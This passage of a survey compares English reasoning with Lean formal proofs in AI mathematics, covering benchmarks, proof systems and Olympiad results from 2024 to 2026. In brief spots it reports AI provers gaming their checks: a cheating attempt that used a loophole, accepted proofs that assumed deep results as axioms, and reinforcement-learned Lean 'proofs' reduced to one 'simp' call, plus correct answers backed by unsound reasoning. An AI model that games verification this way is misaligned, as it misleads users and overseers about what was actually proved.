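Liu and colleagues also tested whether the English stage helps the Lean stage. On miniF2F-Hard, a set of 244 mostly school-level competition problems in hard mode, their full system proved 201. When the prover received the statement with both blanks, it proved 57. When a general model had to find the answer and write the completed Lean statement in a single step, the system proved 38. On PutnamBench, the three setups proved 36, 23 and 19 problems, respectively. Results did not differ on two other sets, where all three proved almost nothing.

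The drop from 201 to 57 isn't a clean measure of what English adds. Provers have little training on statements with two blanks, and the full system includes a second, larger model. The single-step result is more suggestive, because there a general model does both jobs and still does badly. Working out the answer and writing exact Lean at the same time seems to be harder than doing one after the other. (Some of the gap may also come from cheating, since an attempt that used the loophole scored nothing.)

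### An English proof before the Lean proof

In Liu and colleagues' system, the prover receives only the answer from the English stage. In *MathCoPilot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of working from a whole English proof, using 21 problems from the FormalMATH benchmark, three from each of seven areas. In one condition, the model wrote a Lean proof directly from the formal statement. In the other, it first wrote an English proof and then translated it into Lean.

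| Model | Lean directly | English proof first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 21 | 7 of 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 21 | 7 of 21 |

The gains of 14 to 19 percentage points amount to three or four problems per model. Over all 63 attempts, the pass rate doubled from 15.9% to 31.7%. All three models tried the same 21 problems, so the attempts are not independent, but even if they were, the margin of error on the difference would be about 15 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. Six of the ten extra passes came from the three problems on differentiation, where each model went from solving none to solving two. So the result may depend on a couple of problems that happen to suit an English proof.

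The "Lean directly" condition may still have included English reasoning, because these models can reason in English before they write anything the user sees. The experiment may therefore have compared a short English plan with a long one.

An English proof did not help much with the details of the Lean proof. The most common failure was a leftover `sorry`, which occurred 19 times without the English proof and 23 times with it. On one problem about approximating an integral, all three models found the right argument in English but left a gap in the Lean version. In three of the seven areas, including integrals and series, no attempt passed with or without the English proof.

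### Hints that help some models and hurt others

In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gave models much less English, just a hint about which theorem or method to use. Their benchmark has 321 undergraduate and graduate problems, 298 of them with Lean statements. For example, the optional stopping theorem is useful for a problem about the expected time for a random walk to reach either of two boundaries.

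Such hints raised the Lean scores of two general models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, but substantially lowered those of two specialized provers, Goedel-Prover-SFT and Goedel-Prover-DPO. Yuan and colleagues suggest that English guidance interferes with the patterns of formal proof that specialized models have learned.

Their other results point to a simpler reason. When asked to pick the relevant theorem from a list, the two provers were right 21% and 20% of the time, about what guessing among five options would give, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 75% of the time. A model that can't recognize the relevant theorem may not gain much from being told its name. A hint also makes the prompt unlike those the provers trained on, and this may cause the harm, rather than anything about English as a language for mathematics.

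The same benchmark shows that a model's skill in Lean can differ greatly from its skill in English. GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT each proved 10.6% of the theorems in Lean. On a subset recast as questions with an answer to calculate, GPT-5.4 scored 64.2% and Goedel-Prover-SFT 4.9%. GPT-5.4's much better command of the mathematics did not lead it to prove more theorems in Lean than Goedel-Prover-SFT.

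### Single steps and whole theorems

A failed Lean proof doesn't show whether the model lacked a plan or failed on one line. To separate these possibilities, Xie and colleagues divided the solutions to 3,015 exercises from Demidovich's *Problems in Mathematical Analysis* into 26,116 steps. For each step, the model receives the assumptions and everything the solution has already established, and must prove the next claim in Lean. It can also attempt the whole exercise from the original assumptions.

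With eight attempts at each step or theorem, three specialized provers with 7 or 8 billion parameters proved 32–35% of the steps and 3–4% of the whole theorems in the full set. Xie and colleagues also tested larger general models on 280 steps, each from a different exercise.

| Model | Single steps | Whole theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion parameters) | 39.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 81.1% | 8.9% |
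| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.9% | 21.4% |

Compounding can explain part of the difference. An exercise has 8.7 steps on average. If a model proved each step with probability 0.879, independently of the others, it would prove every step of an average exercise about 33% of the time. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than that, presumably because they weren't given the steps. They also had at most 8,192 tokens per attempt, whether they were proving one step or the whole exercise, so some long proofs may not have fitted.

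The independence assumption fails badly for the weaker provers. With a 35% success rate per step, it predicts that they would prove almost no exercises of average length, but they proved about one in 25. Their successes cluster in easy exercises. Provers also don't have to follow the textbook's proof. On the exercises the small provers solved as whole theorems, they could prove only 75–79% of the textbook's steps, so they must often have found a different proof.

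Strong general models can thus write most individual steps of a Lean proof when someone else supplies the plan. The textbook solutions are unusually good English plans because they are complete and correct, and every intermediate claim is already stated in Lean. The high scores on single steps are therefore closer to an upper limit on how much a plan can help than to what a model would score with its own plan.

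### Why Lean makes some problems harder

Part of the difficulty is that Mathlib, Lean's main library, is incomplete. Unlike a textbook proof, a Lean proof can cite a standard theorem only if somebody has formalized it. Yuan and colleagues could not state 23 of their problems in Lean, because Mathlib lacked the necessary definitions or basic results. Some candidate problems in Riemannian geometry, for example, needed the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which Mathlib did not contain. Every model whose results they broke down by mathematical area scored zero on topology.

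Missing material can also make a Lean result look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues tried two theorems about the error of a numerical method for partial differential equations. Lean accepted 12 of 20 attempts, but many of the accepted files assumed the deep facts of analysis as axioms and proved only that the theorem follows from them. In those files, Lean still checked part of the argument. A reader would see the same argument in English as a proof that cites known results, and would want to know whether they are really known.

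Lean also requires details that English proofs often leave out. Dividing by an expression requires a proof that it isn't zero, and swapping a limit with an integral requires a proof that the swap is allowed. Xie and colleagues chose analysis partly because its textbook solutions often leave such conditions implicit. The provers did worst on integrals that depend on a parameter, where these conditions come up constantly, proving at most 20% of single steps and 1% of whole theorems.

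The detail required by a Lean proof sometimes exposes a real mistake. One of Zhang and colleagues' problems asks how a certain integral behaves as x grows, and the expected answer is about −0.10·e^(3.98x)/x. Someone reading this in English accepts the rounding. But the exact coefficient in the exponent is closer to 3.9807, and the ratio of e^(3.9807x) to e^(3.98x) grows without bound, already exceeding 1,000 at x = 10,000. The rounded formula is therefore false as a theorem, though it is fine as a numerical summary. The MathCoPilot system eventually proved the formula with the exact exponent and separately bounded the rounding error.

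Models also have little Lean text to learn from, which Zhang and colleagues blame for the trouble models have in writing it. The errors that Yuan and colleagues describe fit this explanation. Models made up plausible names for library theorems that don't exist, used a linear arithmetic tactic on problems about divisibility, or repeated the same rewriting step without getting anywhere. Changes to Lean add to the problem. GPT-5.4's formal statements of the two differential-equation theorems didn't fit the version of Lean in use, and only Claude Opus 4.7 managed to adapt them.

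But a gap in the library or in the training text can't be the full explanation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on abstract logic problems that need no library, using a proof language small enough to explain in a short prompt. The checker overlooks minor slips in notation and reports the first real error. Models often planned these proofs well but carried them out unreliably. They even wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when asked about those steps separately.

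### English plans, Lean subgoals and repairs

Most current designs use English for the plan and Lean for the details. The model first writes an English argument, then a Lean skeleton that states the main intermediate claims and leaves their proofs blank. Take the theorem that n(n + 1)(n + 2) is always a multiple of 6. The English plan is that among three whole numbers in a row, at least one is even and one is a multiple of 3. The skeleton is:

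```lean
theorem six_divides (n : ℤ) : 6 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := by
  have two : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  have three : 3 ∣ n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) := sorry
  omega
```

The last line calls a tactic for whole-number arithmetic to prove that a number divisible by 2 and by 3 is divisible by 6. Lean can therefore confirm that the plan would work before anyone has proved its parts. Each `sorry` then becomes a smaller problem for a prover. If the prover fails on one, the system can write a new English plan for that part and split it again.

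MathCoPilot sets out its English plan as a chart of steps that a mathematician can inspect and change. Zhang and colleagues ran it on 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed. It proved nine on the first pass and a tenth, the integral with the rounded exponent, after splitting the remaining claims further. For the tenth, it proved a corrected statement rather than the one in the benchmark. This is a good recovery rate, but GPT-5.4 had worked without Lean's feedback or any chance to retry, and the system was never run with the same feedback and number of attempts but no English plan.

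The other half of the design is repairing rejected proofs. Lean reports where a proof fails and often what remains to be proved at that point. English proofs get no equivalent feedback, because a reader who finds an argument unconvincing may be wrong, and may not be able to point to the faulty line.

Yuan and colleagues isolated the effect of Lean's error messages by holding the total number of attempts constant. The model either used every attempt for a new proof or could revise a proof up to three times using the messages. Both models did better with the messages, mostly because they could fix local errors in the code. The remaining failures tended to be unproved claims and misapplied theorems, and the error messages don't show how to fix those.

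Access to the library also helped. Codex, an agent that runs GPT-5.4 and can search files and test its code, proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 had missed on its own. Most of the agents' proofs were short, often because they had found a library theorem that covered most of the proof. Only seven of Codex's proofs chained three or more intermediate results. So searching files and testing code helped more with turning a known argument into valid Lean than with finding a new one.

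### Magenta

Magenta, which Leang and colleagues released in September 2026, plans in English and makes repairs in both English and Lean. One model solves the problem in English and gives a final answer. A second writes the problem and that answer as a Lean theorem. A third compares the theorem with the original question and rejects it if the meaning has changed. A fourth tries to prove the theorem, using the English solution as a guide.

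If Lean rejects the proof, the judging model uses Lean's error message to classify the mistake as coding or mathematical. A coding mistake goes back to the prover, and the English solution stays unchanged. A mathematical mistake goes back to the English reasoner, along with the failed proof and Lean's message. On one 2026 AIME problem, for instance, the reasoner had derived π⁷ instead of π⁶, and the failed proof led it to redo the derivation.

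With K2-Horizon-7B as the English reasoner, Magenta solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The reasoner revised its mathematics an average of 5.7 times per problem. The whole system is larger than this 7-billion-parameter reasoner. It also includes a 32-billion-parameter model that writes the Lean statements, and separate models for the judge and the prover. The prover, Leanstral-1.5, is an agent that can query Lean hundreds of times in one attempt.

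Magenta also solved all 93 problems in three other contests with each of four reasoners. Without Magenta, K2-Horizon-7B solved 74% of them and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 85%, but these models had only one attempt per problem, while Magenta could retry many times. Leang and colleagues don't compare Magenta with an English-only system that has as many retries and uses a model as its judge, so their results don't show whether Lean caused the gain.

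They do test the use of Lean's messages. In one version, the system ignored the messages and wrote a new proof from scratch on each attempt. Retrying works well when each attempt has a reasonable chance of success. On the 2026 AIME, this version solved 29 of 30 problems, while the version that used the messages to correct its proofs solved all 30. On the Olympiad, the version without corrections solved one of six problems, with 8 to 16 attempts at each, while the version with corrections solved all six.

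This effect is large, but it comes from six problems and combines two benefits of messages, which help fix Lean code and help find better mathematics. The version without messages couldn't send a wrong answer back to the English reasoner, so it could only keep trying to prove a false theorem, as happened in the one AIME failure. The Olympiad result therefore shows the value of the whole loop, but doesn't separate the two benefits.

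Leang and colleagues suggest a way to think about how many corrections such a loop needs. Suppose there are N possible answers, and each failure rules out a fraction γ of those that remain. After M failures, N(1 − γ)ᴹ answers are left, so the number of failures is at most

M = log N / log(1/(1 − γ)).

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so N is 1,000. Feedback that halves the number of remaining answers each time would allow at most about ten failures, whereas feedback that eliminates one answer at a time could allow 999. Nobody has measured γ for Magenta. Lean's rejection of a proof shows only that the proof doesn't work, so a language model has to judge whether the answer is also wrong.

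The second ablation removed the judge, the model that compares the Lean theorem with the question. With the judge, the system using the open formalizer certified answers to 63% of the 2026 AIME problems, all of them correct. That is below the 100% in the main results, probably because this test allowed fewer tries at each statement. Without the judge, it certified answers to 37%, or 11 problems, and five were wrong. All 11 Lean proofs were valid, but those five did not prove what the question asked.

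The English explanation also did not always support the same conclusion as the Lean proof, even when the Olympiad answers were correct and the proofs were valid. Leang and colleagues added a final judge that compares the two and asks for a fuller explanation. A system can therefore solve a problem in both languages but give a complete argument in only one.

### Training on formal steps

If Lean's verdicts help while a model solves a problem, they might also help as rewards in training. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists premises about imaginary people, and the model has to decide whether a conclusion is true or false.

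Chen and colleagues trained three versions of a model with reinforcement learning. The first reasoned in English and was rewarded for the right answer. The second also had to write a full Lean proof after its English reasoning. The third, called PRoSFI, paired each English step with a short structured record that listed the premises used, the rule applied and the new conclusion in formal notation. A prover then checked whether each conclusion followed. For a right answer, the second and third versions received a reward of 1 if everything was verified, but only 0.3 if any step failed the check.

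| Training | Right answers, hard set | Right answers, extra set | Sound reasoning, hard set | Sound reasoning, extra set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 91.3% | 87.0% | 22.0% | 11.9% |
| English and full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 83.2% | 33.1% | 10.5% |
| English and structured formal steps | 93.0% | 91.9% | 76.1% | 56.1% |

Chen and colleagues write that requiring Lean proofs lowered accuracy below that of English-only training. In their results, accuracy fell only on the extra set, by the equivalent of about five of the 128 puzzles, and rose by a point on the hard set.

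Full Lean proofs failed more clearly as a way to train good reasoning. The model produced a right answer with a verified proof only 14% of the time on the hard set and 4% on the extra set. Most proofs that Lean accepted were a single call to `simp`, a tactic that tries standard simplifications, so they didn't follow the model's reasoning and couldn't show whether it was valid. The model rarely earned full reward, so it learned mostly from the 0.3 it got for right answers, which may be why its accuracy stayed close to the English-only version's.

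The structured steps raised soundness a lot but changed accuracy only a little. English-only training had taught the model to give right answers with bad reasoning. More than 90% of its answers on the hard set were right, but the judge found valid reasoning behind only 22%. The judge was another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, so these percentages are estimates. On a second kind of puzzle, about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the structured steps raised soundness by 21 to 35 points while accuracy stayed about the same.

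The structured version changed both the format of the reasoning and the basis of the reward, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, it suggests that a practical approach is for a small model to state each claim formally, which it can do, and leave the formal proof to a prover.

### Lean behind an English interface

Some systems leave all the problem-solving in English and use Lean only to judge the result. Feng and Shi (2026), in *Formalize Once, Edit the Rest*, use it to choose among eight answers that a model proposed and ranked. Their method, BASE, writes one answer into a Lean theorem and edits that theorem to fit each of the other answers. This takes about 1.5 calls to the formalizing model instead of eight. BASE returns the highest-ranked answer whose theorem is well formed.

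This selection involves no proof, since a well-formed theorem can be false. BASE beat a method that formalizes each answer separately in all 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 23 points. But both methods use Lean, and the main comparison doesn't include an ordinary majority vote over English answers. Lean accepted the statement of the correct answer 96–100% of the time with BASE, against 67–88% with separate formalization. Much of the gain may come from rejecting fewer good answers for reasons unrelated to their correctness, so that the English model's own ranking determines the choice.

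Feng and Shi also tried the stricter version, with one proof attempt per answer. Accuracy fell to between 4% and 31%, because the prover usually failed even on true theorems. About 7% of the wrong answers received a complete proof because the translation had turned them into provable statements. A list of eight different answers contains at least seven wrong ones, so if the errors were independent, about two lists in five would include a wrong answer with a valid Lean proof. A stronger prover would prove more of the right answers, but it would not by itself remove the bad translations.

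*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arrangement to teaching. Undergraduates type a proof in English or photograph their handwriting. The system splits the proof into small claims, translates them into Lean, checks them and returns feedback in English beside each step. Verified claims turn green, and claims that fail turn yellow with an explanation. Students don't need to know Lean. Guo and colleagues studied the system with 23 participants, alongside its use in a course.

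When LeanSide translates a student's proof into Lean, it must preserve the student's mistakes, because a translation that fixed them would mark a faulty step as correct. A research system can fill a gap in an English argument without reporting it, since it only needs a proof that Lean accepts. LeanSide also shows the student, in English, how it interpreted each step, so that the student can catch a misreading. It warns about steps that are too large for the course even when Lean can verify them, because the student may be expected to explain a step that a prover can fill in automatically.

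## Competition results: Lean provers and English reasoners at the Mathematical Olympiad

The experiments on proofs mostly used small models or small sets of problems, but large developers have run their best systems on the same new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for pre-university students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and graders judge the whole argument, not just the answer.

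Systems that write Lean and those that write English have both done well at the IMO, but these results don't come from a controlled comparison.

### How AlphaProof works

The first strong result came from systems that use formal languages. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), two of its systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 contest. AlphaProof, which writes Lean, solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

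Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof is built around a network with 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Given the goals that remain in a Lean proof, the network proposes tactics and estimates how promising the position is. According to the survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026), the network first learned from 300 billion tokens of text, then from 300,000 examples that each paired a Lean proof state with a tactic to apply to it. The last and largest stage of training was reinforcement learning on 80 million Lean statements.

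A version of Google's Gemini model produced the 80 million Lean statements by translating about a million English problems, because people have written far fewer in Lean. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a wrong translation does less harm here than in a system that has to answer the original question. AlphaProof can still practise on a mistranslated problem, because it tries both to prove and to disprove each statement, and Lean can check either result.

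AlphaProof builds a proof by searching over tactics. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) describe their open software version of this kind of search. The program chooses an unfinished goal, and the network proposes several tactics for it. Lean runs each tactic immediately, and the program discards those that fail. The network evaluates the new goals that the other tactics leave, and the program uses these evaluations to update its estimates for the earlier steps. The program needs only one successful tactic to prove a goal, but it must prove every new goal that tactic leaves. Induction, for example, leaves a base case and an inductive step, and the search can work on them separately.

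The search has to divide its effort between tactics that look good and tactics it has barely tried. AlphaProof adapts the method of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess and Go. In its basic form, AlphaZero's rule picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the estimate of how good move a is, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose that c = 1 and there are two tactics. The search has tried the first eight times, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, so it scores 0.7. It has tried the second once, with Q = 0.4 and P = 0.3, so it scores 0.85. The search explores the second tactic next, although its Q is slightly lower.

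When the search finds a proof, the network trains on it and then proposes better tactics for harder statements. During the contest, AlphaProof also generated many variants of the problem it was trying to solve and trained only on those and the problem itself. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this test-time reinforcement learning. In the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute relays examples of these variants from Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit.

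Problem 1 of 2024 is an example of how an easier variant can help. The task is to find all real numbers α for which the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. In the easier variant, α is a whole number, so the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. Taking n = 2 forces α to be even, and every even α works. The full problem has the same answer, so solving the variant gives that answer and leaves only the values of α that aren't whole numbers to rule out.

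Kripner and Straka cite 100,000 TPU-days of computing for translating the problems and 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. A TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day, so the total is nearly 500 years on a single chip. Test-time training took another 500 TPU-days per problem, although that figure appears to come from a benchmark rather than from the Olympiad.

### How AlphaGeometry adds points and lines

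Lean had little support for the geometry of triangles and circles, so AlphaGeometry 2 used a different formal language and a program that deduces facts from a diagram. In such a system, the problem becomes a list of points and lines, each with its relation to earlier ones, followed by the fact to prove. The program applies its rules repeatedly until it finds no new facts, and the problem is solved if the fact to prove is among those it has found.

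Often the deduced facts don't include the goal, because the proof needs a point that isn't in the problem. For example, the usual proof that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C adds the midpoint D of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match too. The deduction program doesn't add such points, so a language model proposes one, written as a construction in the formal language. The program then starts deducing again with the new point included.

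On Problem 4 of the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line from corner B through the centre I of the inscribed circle, so that angle AEB was 90°. E therefore lay on the circle with diameter AB, and the midpoint L of AB, which the problem had already named, was equally far from A, B and E. This created many pairs of similar triangles, and the system completed the proof 19 seconds after receiving the formal version of the problem.

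The language model may contribute only a single line to such a proof, with the deduction program deriving the rest. As with the Tower of Hanoi, the formal language matters because a machine can carry out the long part. Here, though, the model also has to find a construction that lets the program complete the proof.

### What English reasoners could do in 2024

The two systems scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, and 58 of the 609 contestants did better. The systems didn't compete on the same terms as the contestants, because people translated the problems into formal language by hand and some solutions took up to three days, though one took minutes. Google DeepMind's acknowledgements also credit "informal systems such as final answer determination", so something outside Lean helped find the answers that AlphaProof then had to prove.

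English reasoners' published results were well behind. GPT-4o-mini solved half of the hardest competition problems in the MATH set when Xiong and colleagues tested it in English in 2024, so Scientific American is too harsh in recalling that language-based systems at the time "struggled to do elementary math". But the MATH problems ask only for an answer, and no developer seems to have published an English-only Olympiad result close to 28 points. Google DeepMind tried an English-language system on the 2024 Olympiad problems and reported "great promise" without giving a score, so the gap may have been smaller than the published results suggest.

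ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Prover* (2025) concluded from AlphaProof's success that models using formal language could prove very hard problems "that LLMs using natural language fail to prove". The paper appeared in July, the same month English reasoners reached gold-medal scores.

### English and Lean on the same problems in 2025

OpenAI's entry was an experimental general-purpose model. According to OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, under the contestants' time limits and without tools. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same score for Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, which Willison noted also had no tools.

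Two Lean systems attempted the same problems. ByteDance Seed (2025) entered Seed-Prover at the organizers' invitation, and *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic. People translated the problem statements into Lean for both systems, and each system used a separate program for geometry.

| System | Language of the proofs | Result | Time | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | English | 35 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medallists |
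| Gemini Deep Think | English | 35 points | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO graders |
| Seed-Prover | Lean and a geometry language | 30 points | Three days | IMO graders |
| Aristotle | Lean and a geometry language | Five of six problems | – | Proof-checking software |

Both English systems and Aristotle solved the first five problems, and no system solved the sixth. Seed-Prover officially earned a silver medal, with only two points on Problem 1. Its 4,000-line Lean proof of that problem took four more days to finish. The later claim that Seed-Prover solved five problems counts this late proof. By December 2025, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025), a new version could prove all five in 16.5 hours, though solutions had been public for months by then.

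Scores from different years are hard to compare. The best AI score rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025, but the minimum for a gold medal also rose, from 29 to 35, which suggests that the first five problems of 2025 were relatively easy. Rank is a better guide. About 9.5% of contestants beat Google DeepMind's systems in 2024, and about 4% beat the English systems in 2025, so the progress was real but smaller than the change from silver to gold implies.

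English reasoning took less time in 2025, but it may not have used less computing, because a developer can shorten the time by running more machines at once. About 2,700 chips could finish AlphaProof's 500 TPU-days of work in four and a half hours if the work could be divided evenly. Gemini Deep Think explored many possible solutions in parallel, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's model used substantial computing.

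The English systems also received extensive training. Google DeepMind trained its model further with new reinforcement learning methods and data on proofs, gave it a collection of good solutions, and added general hints about Olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI said its model had no training specific to the Olympiad.

Ordinary public models could get as far by repeatedly checking and correcting their work. *Population-Evolve* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Huang and Yang in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each wrote a solution, then repeatedly looked for errors and corrected them. With this method, the models solved five of the six 2025 problems, far more than they managed without it. So checking helped here too, although the checker was a fallible language model and the proofs were in English. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a similar design,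 in which a trained verifier judges English proofs, and mentions several other models that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems after the contest.

### The English inside the Lean systems

The Lean systems of 2025 also reasoned in English. Harmonic's Aristotle follows the usual design, in which the system plans a proof in English and states the subgoals in Lean. Harmonic calls these subgoals lemmas. A search like AlphaProof's tries to prove them, and if some remain unproved, Aristotle keeps the proved lemmas and revises the others.

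The network that proposes the tactics writes out its reasoning in text before each step and adds English comments to the Lean code. Harmonic's developers had to enforce the comments early in training, but the model later wrote them without enforcement. Harmonic takes this as confirmation that informal reasoning helps the search. The evidence is suggestive, but training can also leave a behavior in place simply because it does no harm.

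Problem 4 shows what Lean added to the English reasoning, because Aristotle fixed a faulty argument while translating it into Lean, and kept the main ideas. The problem concerns infinite sequences of positive whole numbers in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the one before. Aristotle's English draft said that a sequence entering a certain state became strictly decreasing, and that an infinite sequence of this kind must eventually become constant. But a strictly decreasing sequence can't become constant, and one made of positive whole numbers can't be infinite. The draft failed to distinguish sequences that always fall from those that never rise and those that fall at some point.

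Lean also changed how Aristotle proved Problem 1, which is about lines covering points in a triangular grid. The usual argument relies on the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but tedious to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle instead found a more algebraic proof, based on rearrangements that leave nothing in its original place. Seed-Prover's difficulty with the same problem, and AlphaProof's failure on combinatorics the year before, suggest that combinatorics problems like this one are particularly awkward to formalize. The English systems solved Problem 1 within the time limit.

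Seed-Prover provides the closest thing to a controlled test of Lean's feedback on Olympiad problems. On Problem 2 from 2022, it found a proof with a budget equivalent to 64–256 complete attempts when it could revise its work using Lean's error messages and its own summaries. Without revision, it needed a budget of 8,192 attempts. Revision therefore reduced the budget by a factor of at least 32, but this is only one problem, and the summaries may account for some of the reduction.

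For its hardest proofs, Problems 3 and 4 of the 2025 Olympiad, Seed-Prover did much more than respond to error messages. It guessed thousands of properties that might hold and tried to prove or disprove each one. Over several days it collected thousands of proved facts, then used the most promising ones to work on the main problem. Checking each proof in Lean made this practical, because a false statement accepted as fact could have invalidated every result that depended on it.

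The 2025 contest compared English reasoning alone with English reasoning that ended in Lean. The Lean systems needed a complete formal proof as well as an idea, and the official Lean score was five points lower. Lean checks each step of a formal proof, so nobody has to do it by hand. Graders had to read Gemini's English proofs, though they found most of them easy to follow.

### Perfect scores in 2026

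In July 2026, an AI system achieved a perfect score for the first time. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in its family, scored 42 points. Its developer is the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote. Huawei announced a perfect score for its Celia system in the same week. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the organizers graded its solutions.

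It is unclear whether the two companies' proofs were written in Lean or in ordinary prose. Chen and InternetUA present dots-note-3.0 as a large language model and neither mentions Lean, so English or Chinese prose is more likely, but language models can write Lean too. There is even less evidence about Celia's proofs. These two scores therefore can't count as a win for either Lean or prose.

Other 2026 results suggest that both approaches can now reach the maximum score of 42 points. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and a system from the start-up Axiom Math. Das reported 42 points for all four, but the grading was not official. Axiom has a Lean prover, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), but Das may have used a different system. The clearest evidence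 for Lean comes from Magenta, which proved all six problems in Lean, with models doing the translation.

### A lead that lasted about a year

The 2024 result fits the weakest reading of "cannot", which is that particular models had not solved particular problems. Within a year, English reasoners scored higher on new problems from the same contest than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had in 2024. The obstacle in 2024 must therefore have been the models of the time, or how developers trained and ran them, rather than a permanent limit of English.

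The reason formal systems led in 2024 is harder to establish. AlphaProof had Lean's notation, but it also had 80 million practice statements, a search that tested every step and extra training on each hard problem. The practice and the search both depended on automatic proof checking. *Seed-Prover* points out that without such checking, it was hard to train models on English proofs with reinforcement learning. The early lead may therefore have come mostly from checking and the training it made possible. That would also explain why the lead shrank once developers found better ways to train and check English reasoners.

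Olympiad results can't confirm this explanation, because no developer entered the same model with and without Lean on the same computing budget. Even two Lean systems can differ greatly in size, since AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters and Aristotle's has more than 200 billion. Several systems now score 42, the maximum, so we can't tell from their scores which of them is better.

Poor results in Lean have also become outdated quickly. The open prover that Liu and colleagues tested solved fewer than 10% of their Putnam problems, but *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam in Lean and that two other Lean systems solved all 12.

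## Pattern puzzles: rules written as programs and rules written in English

No developer entered the Olympiad with the same system in both Lean and English, but Jeremy Berman came closer to that comparison with the ARC puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet devised. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. In 2024, Berman led a public ranking with a system that wrote the rules in Python. In 2025, Berman kept the design, switched to English rules and scored higher.

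People find the puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, takes more reasoning steps, but each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public.

### One small puzzle

Here each number stands for a color, and 0 is an empty cell:

```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
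0 3 0     0 0 0     2 0 4     0 0 0     0 6 0
0 0 5  →  0 0 0     0 0 0  →  2 0 0     7 1 0  →  ?
0 0 0     0 3 5     2 0 0     2 0 4     0 0 4
```

A model can predict the missing grid directly, or it can first write the rule in Python or English and test it on the examples.

Suppose its first idea is to move every colored cell to the bottom row. That fits the first example. In the second, both 2s land in the same place, so one of them disappears and the output is wrong in one cell out of nine. The mistake suggests that the cells should pile up, as in this program:

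```python
def rule(grid):
    columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):
        colored = [c for c in column if c != 0]
        empty = [0] * (len(column) - len(colored))
        columns.append(empty + colored)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

The interpreter reproduces both example outputs. For the test grid it returns an empty top row, then 0 6 0, then 7 1 4.

The English rule could be "let the colored cells in each column fall to the bottom, keeping their order". The word "fall" conveys much of the rule, because a reader knows that falling things pile up. But no interpreter can run the sentence, so the model has to move the cells itself, both in the examples and in the test grid. If it makes a mistake on an example, it may reject a correct rule.

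Passing the examples doesn't prove a rule right in either language. A shorter program could sort the numbers in each column from smallest to largest. It passes both examples because 0 is the smallest number, but it puts the 6 below the 1 in the test grid. Few people would think of this rule, since colors have no natural order.

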